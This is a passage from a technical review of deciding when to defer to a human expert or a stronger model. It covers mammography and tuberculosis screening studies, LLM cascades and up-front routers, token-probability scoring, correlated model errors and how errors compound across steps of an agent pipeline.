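The last version cut the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman and recalls for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000. False positives fell by 25% according to the paper's abstract, but by about 20% according to the specificities in the table. The version tuned to catch cancers lowered specificity by one point, which means roughly ten more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. This drop still counted as "non-inferior" because the threshold for the statistical test was a loss of up to five points.

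The gain was larger on an American dataset with a different diagnostic model. Specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9% at the same sensitivity as a single reader, with half the readings. But the test set had only about 30 cancers, so detecting one more or one fewer would change sensitivity by about three points.

The tuberculosis results are the most useful for anyone designing a router. Dvijotham and colleagues took chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka and paired CoDoC with five commercial models. All five models were better than the radiologists overall, but deferring some cases to the radiologists still improved three of them, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points. It did not improve the two strongest. To find out why, the researchers gave the router an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and allowing it up to ten separate bands of scores in which to defer. Even then it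 barely improved on those two models. The score did not indicate where the radiologists were better, so more data or a better threshold would not have helped. A router that also used the image might have.

All of these results come from simulations on old records. The clinicians had given their opinions during their ordinary work, on a normal mix of cases, and CoDoC did not affect anyone's treatment. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting hypothetical.

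### What happened in live screening

Later studies in working clinics mostly tested more cautious designs. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 460,000 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal, left uncertain ones untagged, and showed an alert if a radiologist cleared a highly suspicious one. Radiologists still read every scan. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled no more women. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so this comparison depends on statistical adjustment.

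*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a randomized trial in Sweden called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In the intervention group, a commercial model gave each examination a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination.

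In the interim analysis of 80,000 women, the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the control group's 83,231. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

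The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial tested whether the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, so the trial narrowly met that limit.

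MASAI routes scans by predicted cancer risk, not by how likely the model is to fail. A large, obvious tumour scores 10 and goes to two radiologists, although the model is almost certainly right. A router built on the rule b(x) − c(x) > p(x) might leave that scan to the model and send a doctor an ambiguous scan that scores 6.

Even when a doctor reads every scan, it still makes sense to use risk scores to choose which scans get a second reading, because a second reader can catch a missed cancer only in a scan that contains one. Earlier studies of the same software found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers among the scans scoring 10. If 1,000 women have six detectable cancers and 88% of these are in the top tenth of scans, about one in 19 of those scans contains a cancer, compared with about one in 1,250 of the rest.

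The trial can't show how much of the gain came from routing, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores and, for the riskier scans, marks on suspicious areas. It is strong evidence for the combination of routing, scores and marks, but it provides little evidence about failure prediction.

A pipeline can also predict when the doctor will disagree with the model. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) describes one that does this for radiologists reading chest X-rays. The labels come from routine work, since nobody has to establish who was right. But disagreements occurred in only 6.5% of cases, and the expected reduction in clinicians' workload was a modest 4.8%.

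### Doctors as a limited and changeable backup

Screening programmes want routing largely because they lack radiologists. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes a worldwide shortage that makes double reading hard to sustain. A fixed penalty for each case sent to a radiologist does not capture this shortage, because it sets no limit on the total, and a clinic with capacity for 100 readings cannot do a 101st.

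When the doctor can't read every case, the system can rank cases by b(x) − p(x), the gain from asking, and send the top ones until the doctor's time runs out. Suppose the doctor in the melanoma example has time for 100 of the 400 cases. Ragged moles gain 0.22 each and rashes gain 0.10, so the moles go first and the total is 53 errors. Any penalty for asking between 0.10 and 0.22 would produce the same choice, so the shortage has the same effect as a higher penalty. The right penalty is hard to find during training because a small change can swing a system from deferring nothing to deferring everything. Designers often train the router first and then use past cases to set a cut-off that matches the staff they have.

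Counting readings can also overstate the time saved. In the German study, the mean reading time was 39 seconds for scans tagged normal and 67 seconds for the others. Tagged scans made up 59% of the AI group, so removing them entirely would save about 46% of the reading time. CoDoC's two-thirds cut in readings is probably also a smaller cut in reading time, since the remaining cases take longer to read.

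Doctors' answers also change when they can see the model's. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement would have been better. If a doctor adopts the model's answer in a share a of the deferred cases, regardless of who is right, the gain from asking falls from b − p to (1 − a)(b − p). For the rashes, the gain is 0.10 without copying and must exceed 0.05 to justify asking, so asking stops being worthwhile once the doctor copies the model half the time.

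Both live studies included steps to limit this. The German radiologists read each scan before any alert appeared. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, so they were clearly not accepting them automatically, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The "normal" tag is more worrying because it was visible from the start. Radiologists may have read those scans quickly because the scans were easy or because the tag reassured them, and the reading times fit both explanations. The Swedish radiologists first looked at each image without the marks, but they already knew its risk score.

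A doctor's average accuracy can also mislead the router. Suppose a doctor is right on 98% of easy cases and 68% of hard ones, and nine cases in ten are easy. The average is 95%. A router that uses 95% for b will send the doctor a hard case that the model has a 75% chance of getting right, even though the doctor's chance is only 68%. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, found a similar problem when the backup was another model. The backup's error rate on the cases it received could be more than ten times the simple model's error rate on the cases it kept. This was partly because the backup had memorized training examples, which made it look accurate on them, and the router learned to defer such cases.

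Doctors may also behave differently when they see only hard cases. Constant difficulty is tiring, but a reader who expects to find cancer may look harder, or may recall too many healthy women. CoDoC's archived data cannot show which effect is stronger. The data are somewhat reassuring about changes of staff, since the router improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader whose opinions it had not learned from.

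The problem is worse when the same people supply the labels. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) considers a firm that has no record of the correct answers and trains its pipeline on its own experts' judgements. Suppose 80% of the experts can only guess on one group of people, the other 20% can only guess on a second group, and all of them are otherwise always right. A randomly chosen expert is then right 60% of the time on the first group and 90% on the second. Keswani and colleagues prove that further training on the pipeline's own decisions does not reduce this gap, because the majority's mistakes count as correct answers. Their remedy is to start with some outside knowledge of which expert suits which cases. Cancer screening mostly avoids the problem because biopsies and later diagnoses show who was right. An office pipeline that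 sends doubtful invoices to a clerk may never get such a check, in which case the clerk's b would be a guess.

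## Single-query cascades: trying a cheap model first

A stronger model's success rate as a backup is much easier to measure than a doctor's, because a designer can run the model on thousands of past questions and see where it does better than the cheap model. Most research on using stronger models as backups concerns single questions, where one answer is the whole task.

In a cascade, the cheap model answers first and the router scores its answer. If the score is below a threshold, the next model answers the question from scratch. If two models cost c₁ and c₂ per question and the router sends a fraction D of questions to the second, the average cost per question is c₁ + D·c₂. For example, if c₁ = 1, c₂ = 10 and D = 0.3, the average cost is 4, compared with 10 for always using the stronger model.

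The alternative is to choose a model before any answer exists. Papers usually use "routing" only for this approach, but this report calls it "up-front routing". Only one model answers each question, so sending 30% of questions to the stronger model costs 3.7 in the same example, and hard questions get answered sooner. But the router must choose based on the question alone.

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built an early cascade from commercial language models. They trained DistilBERT, a very small language model, to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was right. An optimizer then picked three models and two thresholds to fit a budget. For the task of telling from news headlines which way the gold price was moving, the cascade first tried GPT-J, a cheap model, and accepted its answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-Large, with a threshold of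 0.37, and if that answer was also rejected, it used GPT-4. The gap between the thresholds is roughly what the cost rule predicts, since rejecting GPT-J's answer leads to another cheap call while rejecting J1-Large's leads to an expensive one.

This cascade cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong on about 6% of all headlines. Cascades that matched the best single model cost 98% less on headlines, 73% less on a legal task and 59% less on reading comprehension. The method needs labelled examples that resemble the questions it will later be used to answer.

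The best-known up-front router is *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024). *RouteLLM* used about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to train several predictors of the chance that a strong model would beat a weak one on a given question. The question went to the strong model when that chance was above a threshold. This cut costs by more than half on public benchmarks with little loss of quality. In one test, the router closed half the quality gap between the weak model and GPT-4 by sending GPT-4 about 37% of the questions, compared with about 50% if the questions had been chosen at random.

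### Scoring an answer from its token probabilities

A cascade that produces free text has to reduce the probabilities of many tokens to one score. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two obvious methods, summing the log probabilities and averaging them, are both biased by length. Log probabilities are zero or negative, so an extra token can never raise the sum, and long answers look doubtful even when each token is likely. Averaging tends to overcorrect, so the router sends too many short answers to the next model. An average can also hide one very unlikely token among many likely ones.

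Suppose the refund agent's small model writes three outputs. A is a two-token order number, and each token has a probability of 0.80. B is a 20-token summary of the complaint, and each token has a probability of 0.93. C is a ten-token sentence containing an order number, with a probability of 0.30 for a misread digit and 0.99 for each of the other nine tokens. A and B are correct, and C is wrong.

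| Output | Sum of logs | Average log | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, right | −0.45 | −0.22 | 0.80 |
| B: long, right | −1.45 | −0.07 | 0.93 |
| C: one bad digit, wrong | −1.29 | −0.13 | 0.30 |

If the router can send on only the output with the lowest score, it sends B when scoring by the sum, A when scoring by the average, and C, the correct choice, when scoring by the lowest token.

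The lowest token probability is one example of a quantile, which is the value a given fraction of the way up the sorted list of token probabilities. Quantile 0 is the lowest value and quantile 0.5 is the median. Gupta and colleagues tested several quantiles with two sizes of FLAN-T5, an open model from Google. Quantile 0 was good at catching repetition and unknown characters in translations. Quantile 0.8 picked out short, uncertain outputs, because the model tended to assign higher probabilities to later tokens. In the example above, quantile 0.8 would wrongly pick A.

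The table shows how much each score improved over forwarding questions at random, measured by the area under the curve of quality against the share of questions forwarded.

| Task | Sum | Average | Quantile 0 | Quantile 0.8 | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
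| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |

No fixed score works everywhere, and on trivia the sum is much worse than chance. The learned rule is a small network that takes all the quantiles, the sum and the average as input. It is the most consistent method, though the plain sum beats it on Swahili.

On tasks with right and wrong answers, the network's training label is 1 only if the large model is right and the small one is wrong, so the network learns to predict when sending a question to the large model will help, as in learning to defer.

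### When the cheap model's confidence is enough

A cascade that uses only the cheap model's confidence relies on the least confident answers having the most to gain from a second model. Jitkrittum and colleagues state exactly when this holds. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities that the first and second models answer question x correctly. Confidence gives the best possible trade-off if ranking questions by p₁ gives the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂.

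A confidence threshold can work even when the second model is better at some questions than others. Suppose p₁ is 0.9 on easy questions, 0.7 on medium ones and 0.5 on hard ones, while p₂ is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The gains from switching are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30, so the cheap model's least confident answers are still the right ones to send on. But if there are also some nearly impossible questions, like the refund agent's blurred photographs, with p₁ at 0.2 and p₂ at 0.25, the threshold would send these on first, for a gain of only 0.05.

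Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. Their first model recognized all the categories in ImageNet, a large photo collection. They trained versions of the second model on every dog picture and varying fractions of the others. When the second model was trained on all the pictures, using it whenever the first model's confidence was low worked about as well as any other rule. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of the non-dog pictures, this rule sent it many pictures that it classified poorly, and a rule that also used the second model's confidence did much better.

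That rule requires running the second model on every picture, which a cascade is meant to avoid. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict the gain from running the second model, using only the first model's output. The network learned to send mainly pictures of dogs to the second model. It also helped when some categories had random labels, so that neither model could do well, and when the mix of categories changed after training. But when the second model's training set included 8% of the non-dog pictures, one version of the network fitted its own training data closely and failed on new pictures. A designer with few labelled questions may be better off using only the first model's confidence.

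### Combining up-front routing with a cascade

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) treats both methods as the same calculation done at different times. An up-front router estimates each model's quality q and cost c on the question and picks the model with the largest q − λc, where λ is how much quality the user would give up to save one unit of cost. A cascade repeats the calculation with updated estimates after each answer, comparing stopping with every possible continuation.

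In one of their examples, the first model has an estimated quality of 0.5 and the second 0.8. The first model then gives a long answer with only 30% confidence. This suggests that the question is hard, so the estimates fall to 0.3 and 0.6. The gain from switching is still 0.3, even though the first model's estimate has fallen. If the second model costs 2, switching is worthwhile at λ = 0.1, where that cost is equivalent to 0.2 in quality, but not at λ = 1, where it is equivalent to 2.

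An ordinary threshold does not use that second update. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that, apart from some technical assumptions, it matches their best cascade only if each model costs the same on every question, the estimates for models that have not yet run are the same on every question, and a chain of models is only as good as its last model.

They also propose cascade routing, which can start with any model, skip some, and go back to a cheaper one if an expensive model's answer looks bad. The table compares the methods by the area under the quality-cost curve, as a percentage.

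| Method | Software issues, ten models | Mathematics and coding | Open-ended reasoning, Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing models without looking at the question | 40.5 | 45.2 | 79.1 |
| Up-front routing | 40.5 | 58.2 | 79.3 |
| Cascade with a fixed threshold | 38.5 | 47.0 | 79.2 |
| Their improved cascade | 53.2 | 52.6 | 79.2 |
| Cascade routing | 54.1 | 58.2 | 79.9 |

The differences come mostly from the quality estimates. On the software issues, the researchers assumed that the router could run the benchmark's own tests on each answer, so its estimates were certain after a model answered, though weak beforehand. The fixed threshold still did badly because, with a pass-or-fail score, it must either accept every answer or reject every failure. If it rejects every failure, an issue that no model can fix goes through all ten models. On mathematics and coding, the router was given the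 benchmark each question came from and had specialist models for each, which made up-front routing very effective. On open-ended reasoning, the estimates were not good either before or after a model answered, and no method helped much. Few working pipelines have tests as reliable as those in the first column.

*Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (Chen, Chen and Yen, 2026) describes a cascade that checks the smaller model both before and after it answers. First, a small network uses the model's internal activity to predict whether it can answer correctly. If so, the model answers, and the router accepts the answer only if the model gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.9. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a cascade from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one scored 83.2%, compared with 83.6% for the larger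 model alone, and used 36% less computation. Without the first check, the cascade scored 1.3 points below the larger model instead of 0.4.

The saving almost vanished on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the network had not trained on. The network predicted that the small model could handle only 21 of the 448 questions, and computation fell by 4%. The small model got 14 of those 21 right (67%), compared with 32% of the whole set. The network could therefore still pick out easier questions, but there were very few of them.

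Up-front routing looks weaker when the aim is to beat the best single model. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested it with 15 models on a mix of familiar benchmarks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 92.3%, and perfect routing would have scored 96.7%. None of four trained or prompted routers reliably closed any of that gap. One, GPT-5-mini given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to Claude Opus 4.8.

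A cascade did much better at a different task, saving money. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the cascade switched to Opus 4.8 when agreement between the answers was low. This agreement score had an AUROC of 0.90. On questions not used to set the threshold, the cascade was about 11 points more accurate than a random mix of the two models at the same cost. When Josef Chen added noise to the score until its AUROC was close to 0.5, the advantage shrank to about one point. These results don't show that cascades are better than up-front routing in general, because the up-front routers were meant to raise accuracy above the best model's and the cascade was not.

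### Errors that models share

As with doctors, a backup model's average accuracy can overstate how well it does on the questions it receives, because models tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose the first model is wrong on a share e₁ of questions and the second on a share e₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, the chance that the second model fails when the first has failed is

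e₂ + ρ·√(e₂(1 − e₂)(1 − e₁)/e₁).

Josef Chen found an average ρ of 0.46 between pairs of the 15 models on the mixed benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among six models of similar accuracy the average was 0.42, and between repeated attempts by one model it was 0.80. The table applies these figures to a cheap model that is wrong 20% of the time.

| Backup | Its accuracy | ρ | Share of the cheap model's errors it fixes |
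|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, unrelated errors | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 0.38 | 67% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 0.46 | 62% |
| Different model, no stronger | 80% | 0.42 | 46% |
| The same model again | 80% | 0.80 | 16% |

Even if the router could spot every wrong answer, switching at ρ = 0.46 would cut the error rate from 20% to only 7.6%, compared with 2% if the models' errors were unrelated. The correlation can also make switching cost more than it saves. If an error costs 10 and a call to the stronger model costs 7, switching on a known error saves 2 on average when errors are unrelated but loses 0.8 at ρ = 0.46. These correlations are averages over many model pairs, so a designer should count how many of the cheap model's actual errors the intended backup fixes.

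The last two rows suggest that a different model is a better second try than the same one, even if it is no stronger. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with this. When small models estimated rough quantities, the correlation of their errors was 0.91 for two attempts by one model and 0.59 for attempts by different models. Those figures measure the size and direction of numerical errors, so they cannot be used in the formula above.

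Shared errors also weaken any score based on agreement between models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard of 71 models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. A router that accepts an answer whenever two models agree would accept a wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both fail on the first leaderboard. Accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

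The problem can be worse in a specialized field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Choosing a backup from another company helps only slightly. In Josef Chen's mixed benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.53 within a company's models and 0.46 between companies. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much structure two models' answers shared by compressing their text together, as a file archiver would. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least shared structure had about half as much shared failure, after correcting for chance, as the pairs with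 the most (0.086 against 0.167). Differences in meaning between the answers barely predicted shared failure. The link between shared structure and shared failure is fairly weak for individual pairs, and nobody has yet shown that choosing a backup this way improves a cascade.

A cascade spends the most on questions that no available model can answer correctly. Josef Chen found that all 67 models in one pool failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). On multiple-choice GPQA, at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 questions, perhaps by a lucky guess. When he removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, all the models failed on the same ten. Most steps in a pipeline, such as reading an order number from an email, also have no answer options. A router that can recognize the steps no model will get right should skip the stronger models and ask a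 person straight away.

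## How errors and confidence add up across steps

Unlike a cascade for single questions, a pipeline usually fails if any one of its steps fails, so low error rates at each step can add up to a high one overall. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a workflow system that handled 8,728 patients at three clinics during 2025. In 97.08% of runs, the system's call to the clinic's health-record software created an order, correct or not. If a workflow needed five such calls and they failed independently, all five would succeed about 86% of the time (0.9708⁵), and with ten calls the rate would fall to about 74%.

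These figures are only illustrations, because each run had one such call and the failures were not independent. The success rate was 99.0% at one clinic, 100% at another and 88.9% at the third, where complicated permissions blocked many orders. If calls were independent within each clinic, ten would all succeed 90% of the time at the first clinic and 31% at the third, and the average over all runs would be 79% rather than 74%. If every failure instead came from a missing permission that blocked all the calls in a run, 97% of runs with ten calls would succeed, the same as with one call.

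### The product rule and its bounds

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves how far dependence between steps can move the result. Let pₜ be the success rate of step t and R the chance that the whole run succeeds. If the run is right only when every step is right, then

1 − Σ(1 − pₜ) ≤ R ≤ the smallest pₜ.

R equals its lower bound when no two failures fall in the same run, and its upper bound when the other steps fail only in runs where the weakest step also fails. If the steps fail independently, R is the product p₁·p₂·…·pₙ. For ten calls that each succeed 97.08% of the time, the bounds are 71% and 97%, and the product is 74%. The product is close to the lower bound because rare, independent failures seldom fall in the same run.

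The bounds are too wide to be of much use for long runs. For twenty steps with a 95% success rate each, they are 0 and 95%, while the product of the success rates is 36%. The bounds also hold only if no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Otherwise, R may exceed the success rate of the weakest step.

### Dependence between steps

Good estimates for each step may not give a good estimate for the run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this with a coin example in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose a run needs two steps to succeed, each step succeeds half the time, and the estimate for each is 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If each step has its own coin, the run succeeds 25% of the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails on the same coin, the run never succeeds.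 Multiplying the estimates gives 25% in all three cases.

For two steps, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their successes. Positive correlation is common because steps share causes. In the refund agent, a blurred photograph can spoil both the order number and the description of the damage. Negative correlation is also possible, for example if a long search in one step leaves too little time for the next.

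For longer pipelines there is an exact rule. Let qₜ be the chance that step t succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. Then R = q₁·q₂·…·qₙ, whatever the dependence. The usual shortcut multiplies the overall success rates pₜ instead. Lin and colleagues prove that at step k the two differ by

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ·√(pₖ(1 − pₖ))·√((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that all the steps before k succeeded, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and success at step k. Suppose ρₖ is 0.1 and the step succeeds 90% of the time overall. If 80% of runs are still free of errors when they reach the step, its success rate on those runs is 91.5%. If only 20% are, the rate is 96%. The same weak correlation raises the success rate more late in a long run, when fewer runs are still free of errors.

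A designer can measure qₜ directly from past runs, but needs labels for each step and enough runs without earlier errors. If each step is independently correct 95% of the time, only 36% of runs are still free of errors after twenty steps. Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the shortcut's total error, but it becomes useless on long runs. For twenty steps that are each correct 90% of the time, a correlation of about 0.13 raises the limit above 1.

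To measure dependence between steps in a working agent, Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B 512 times on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with up to 50 steps per run. A planner built into the simulation computes how many steps remain to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it didn't increase that number. After twenty steps, 62% of runs were free of errors, while multiplying the step success rates gives 49%. After fifty, the figures were 27% and 14%. The correlation was 0.04 under this lenient definition of a correct step and 0.40 under a strict one that required progress.

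Dependence made the product too low, but agents' stated confidence can easily make it too high. In a second experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions, and the researchers multiplied together its confidence scores for the four answers. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one set of chains with measurable dependence, overconfidence raised the product by 0.47, while dependence raised the real success rate by only 0.05. A small model trained to combine the same confidence scores removed most of the error. For a short pipeline, a designer should probably correct the step estimates before accounting for dependence.

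### How a small bias grows

Suppose a router predicts a 97% chance of success for every step, but the steps succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another. This error of two percentage points seems harmless for a single decision.

| Steps | Estimated success of the run | Real success of the run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 95% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 86% | 77% | 1.11 |
| 10 | 74% | 60% | 1.23 |
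| 20 | 54% | 36% | 1.52 |
| 50 | 22% | 8% | 2.83 |

The ratio of predicted to actual success rates grows exponentially with the number of steps. The gap in percentage points peaks at about 25 steps and then shrinks, because both rates approach zero. At twenty steps, the gap is large enough to reverse a routing decision. If a failed run costs 100 and a person could do the whole task perfectly for 55, the router calculates an expected loss of 46 from the agent and lets it proceed, but the actual expected loss is 64.

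An estimate that is right on average can still mislead a router that accepts only high scores. Suppose half the steps have a true success rate of 0.93 and half have 0.83, and in both groups the estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. A router that accepts only steps rated above 0.95 will accept only those rated 0.98, all of which have a true rate of 0.93. Ten such steps seem to have an 82% chance of all succeeding, but the real chance is 48%.

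With a threshold of 0.85, the accepted steps would have an average estimate of 0.91 and a true average of 0.90. A stricter threshold therefore selects better steps, but their scores overrate them more, because a score is more likely to be very high if its error is positive. The same overrating happens when a router keeps the highest-rated of several attempts. Rescaling the scores using past outcomes corrects this, and here it lowers 0.98 to 0.93.

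A threshold on stated confidence can also miss the step where a run goes wrong. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, average confidence in the first wrong action was 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The bias in a model's confidence can also change during a run. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions that required several searches, and asked it at each step to estimate its chance of eventually getting the answer right. The estimates were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The calibration error over all steps was 0.125, which doesn't show how large the late error was or that the model went from underconfident to overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the questions correctly, but it was overconfident at every step, by 25 points early in the run and 61 points late in the run (though the late figure comes from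 only 13 estimates).

Part of the drift arises because runs that last longer are more likely to fail. Runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time, while runs that reached the six-step limit succeeded 13% of the time. An agent's confidence should therefore fall as a run gets longer, but these agents' confidence didn't fall enough. On ALFWorld, a simple model that used only the step number ranked successful runs above failed ones with an AUROC of 0.76. The AUROC was 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence and 0.29, well below chance, for Llama-3.1-8B's. A designer should check calibration separately for early and late steps, and check whether the agent's confidence improves on predictions made from the step count alone.

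### Passing uncertainty forward

Several methods carry doubt from earlier steps into later estimates. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) gives each step an uncertainty score uₜ and a weight wₜ, then adds up the products:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

A learned function sets each weight based on the agent's current situation and history. In the refund agent, doubt about the order number should get much more weight than doubt about the wording of the reply.

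UProp starts from the facts that the agent doesn't know, written θ, such as which of two orders the customer means. It measures how strongly the agent's decisions depend on θ, using mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The total splits into one term per step:

I(θ; a₁…aₙ | s₀) = Σ I(θ; aₜ | hₜ₋₁),

where s₀ is the starting state, aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ₋₁ is everything that happened before it. To estimate a term, UProp samples alternative paths and compares the actions that the agent would take on them. If the agent would pay a refund on one path and refuse it on another, the step contributes a lot. If every path leads to the same action, it contributes almost nothing.

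Neither total is a probability of success, so a router would have to use past runs to convert it into one. UProp also needs extra model calls for its samples. Lin and colleagues note a problem with sampling methods in general, which is that an agent can't safely repeat a run that sends messages or deletes files. Their experiments did not include SAUP or UProp, so they don't show whether either method beats a simple product.

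The review also covers methods that produce probabilities. A Bayesian network links the signals from each stage to the chance that the stage is wrong, and links each stage to the ones that use its output. It can estimate whether the run will fail and which stage is probably responsible, so a router can choose which stage to retry.

A Markov chain allows for recovery, which the product rule leaves out. It describes the agent as moving between a few states until it succeeds or fails. Suppose that at each step an agent on track has a 20% chance of finishing successfully, a 10% chance of going off track and a 70% chance of staying on track. When off track, it has a 30% chance of recovering, a 20% chance of failing for good and a 50% chance of staying off track. If r₁ and r₂ are the chances of eventual success from the two states, then

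r₁ = 0.2 + 0.7r₁ + 0.1r₂ and r₂ = 0.3r₁ + 0.5r₂.

The solution is r₁ = 0.83 and r₂ = 0.50. A router could compare these with a backup's success rate and decide whether to intervene as soon as the agent goes off track. The calculation assumes that the probabilities depend only on the current state, so an agent that has gone off track three times has the same chance of success as one that has done so once.

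### Accuracy on inherited inputs

A step's accuracy in a working pipeline combines two different numbers. Let a be its accuracy when its input is right, and r the chance that it still produces the right result when its input is wrong. If the previous steps are right with probability R₁, the step's overall accuracy is

R₁·a + (1 − R₁)·r.

Suppose the refund agent finds the correct order 90% of the time, and its policy check is right 98% of the time for the correct order but only 10% of the time for a wrong one. The check is then right 89% of the time overall. A designer who saw only that figure might switch the policy check to a stronger model. But even a model that made no mistakes on correct orders would raise the figure by less than two points, and reading the order number more accurately would help far more.

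Chen, Shu and Ren (2026) measured this effect in *PCFBench*, using a four-stage pipeline for designing photonic crystal fibres, which are optical fibres with a pattern of tiny holes. The pipeline identifies the type of fibre from images, estimates its properties, explains why it loses light and proposes a design change. They ran it once giving the later stages correct information from the earlier ones, and once giving them the pipeline's own predictions.

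| Measure, with GPT-4o-mini at every stage | Correct upstream input | Predicted upstream input |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the fibre's properties | 0.620 | 0.480 |
| Explaining the loss of light | 0.545 | 0.395 |
| Choosing which parameter to change | 0.485 | 0.325 |
| End-to-end success | 0.380 | 0.215 |

End-to-end success requires both the right type of fibre and the right direction of change, so errors in identifying the fibre directly lower it. The third row better isolates how much earlier mistakes reduce the last stage's accuracy. Even with correct inputs, the last stage chose the right parameter less than half the time, so checking the earlier stages could fix only part of the problem.

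The same experiment gives rough values for a and r. The last stage chose the right direction 73.5% of the time when the pipeline had identified the fibre correctly and 31.5% of the time when it had not. Some of that difference may arise because fibres that are hard to identify are also hard to improve.

Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *Planner-as-Router*, report preliminary figures that seem to show errors compounding much faster. Their planner chooses a cheap, medium or expensive model for each subtask before work begins. They multiplied the models' accuracies on standalone tasks to predict the success rate on workflows that chain several subtasks. The predicted rate was 77.5% and the actual rate was 25.0%. With the most expensive model at every step, the predicted rate was 43.1% and the actual rate was 27.8%.

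The standalone accuracies come from a pilot with only 21 tasks, and the two comparisons used different sets of tasks. This may be why the cheaper mix of models has the higher prediction. Singh and colleagues also warn that subtasks may be harder inside a workflow than on their own. That difference in difficulty, or chance, probably accounts for the whole shortfall. The product of the steps' accuracies on correct inputs already counts a run as failed at its first error, so any later errors it causes can't push success below that product. The pilot is better evidence that standalone tests overstate a step's accuracy inside a workflow than that errors amplify each other.

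### Recovery from an upstream fault

The value of r depends partly on whether a later step has enough information to detect the mistake. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested this with 120 arithmetic word problems. They call the property re-derivability, which is how much of its required information a stage can rebuild from the original problem.

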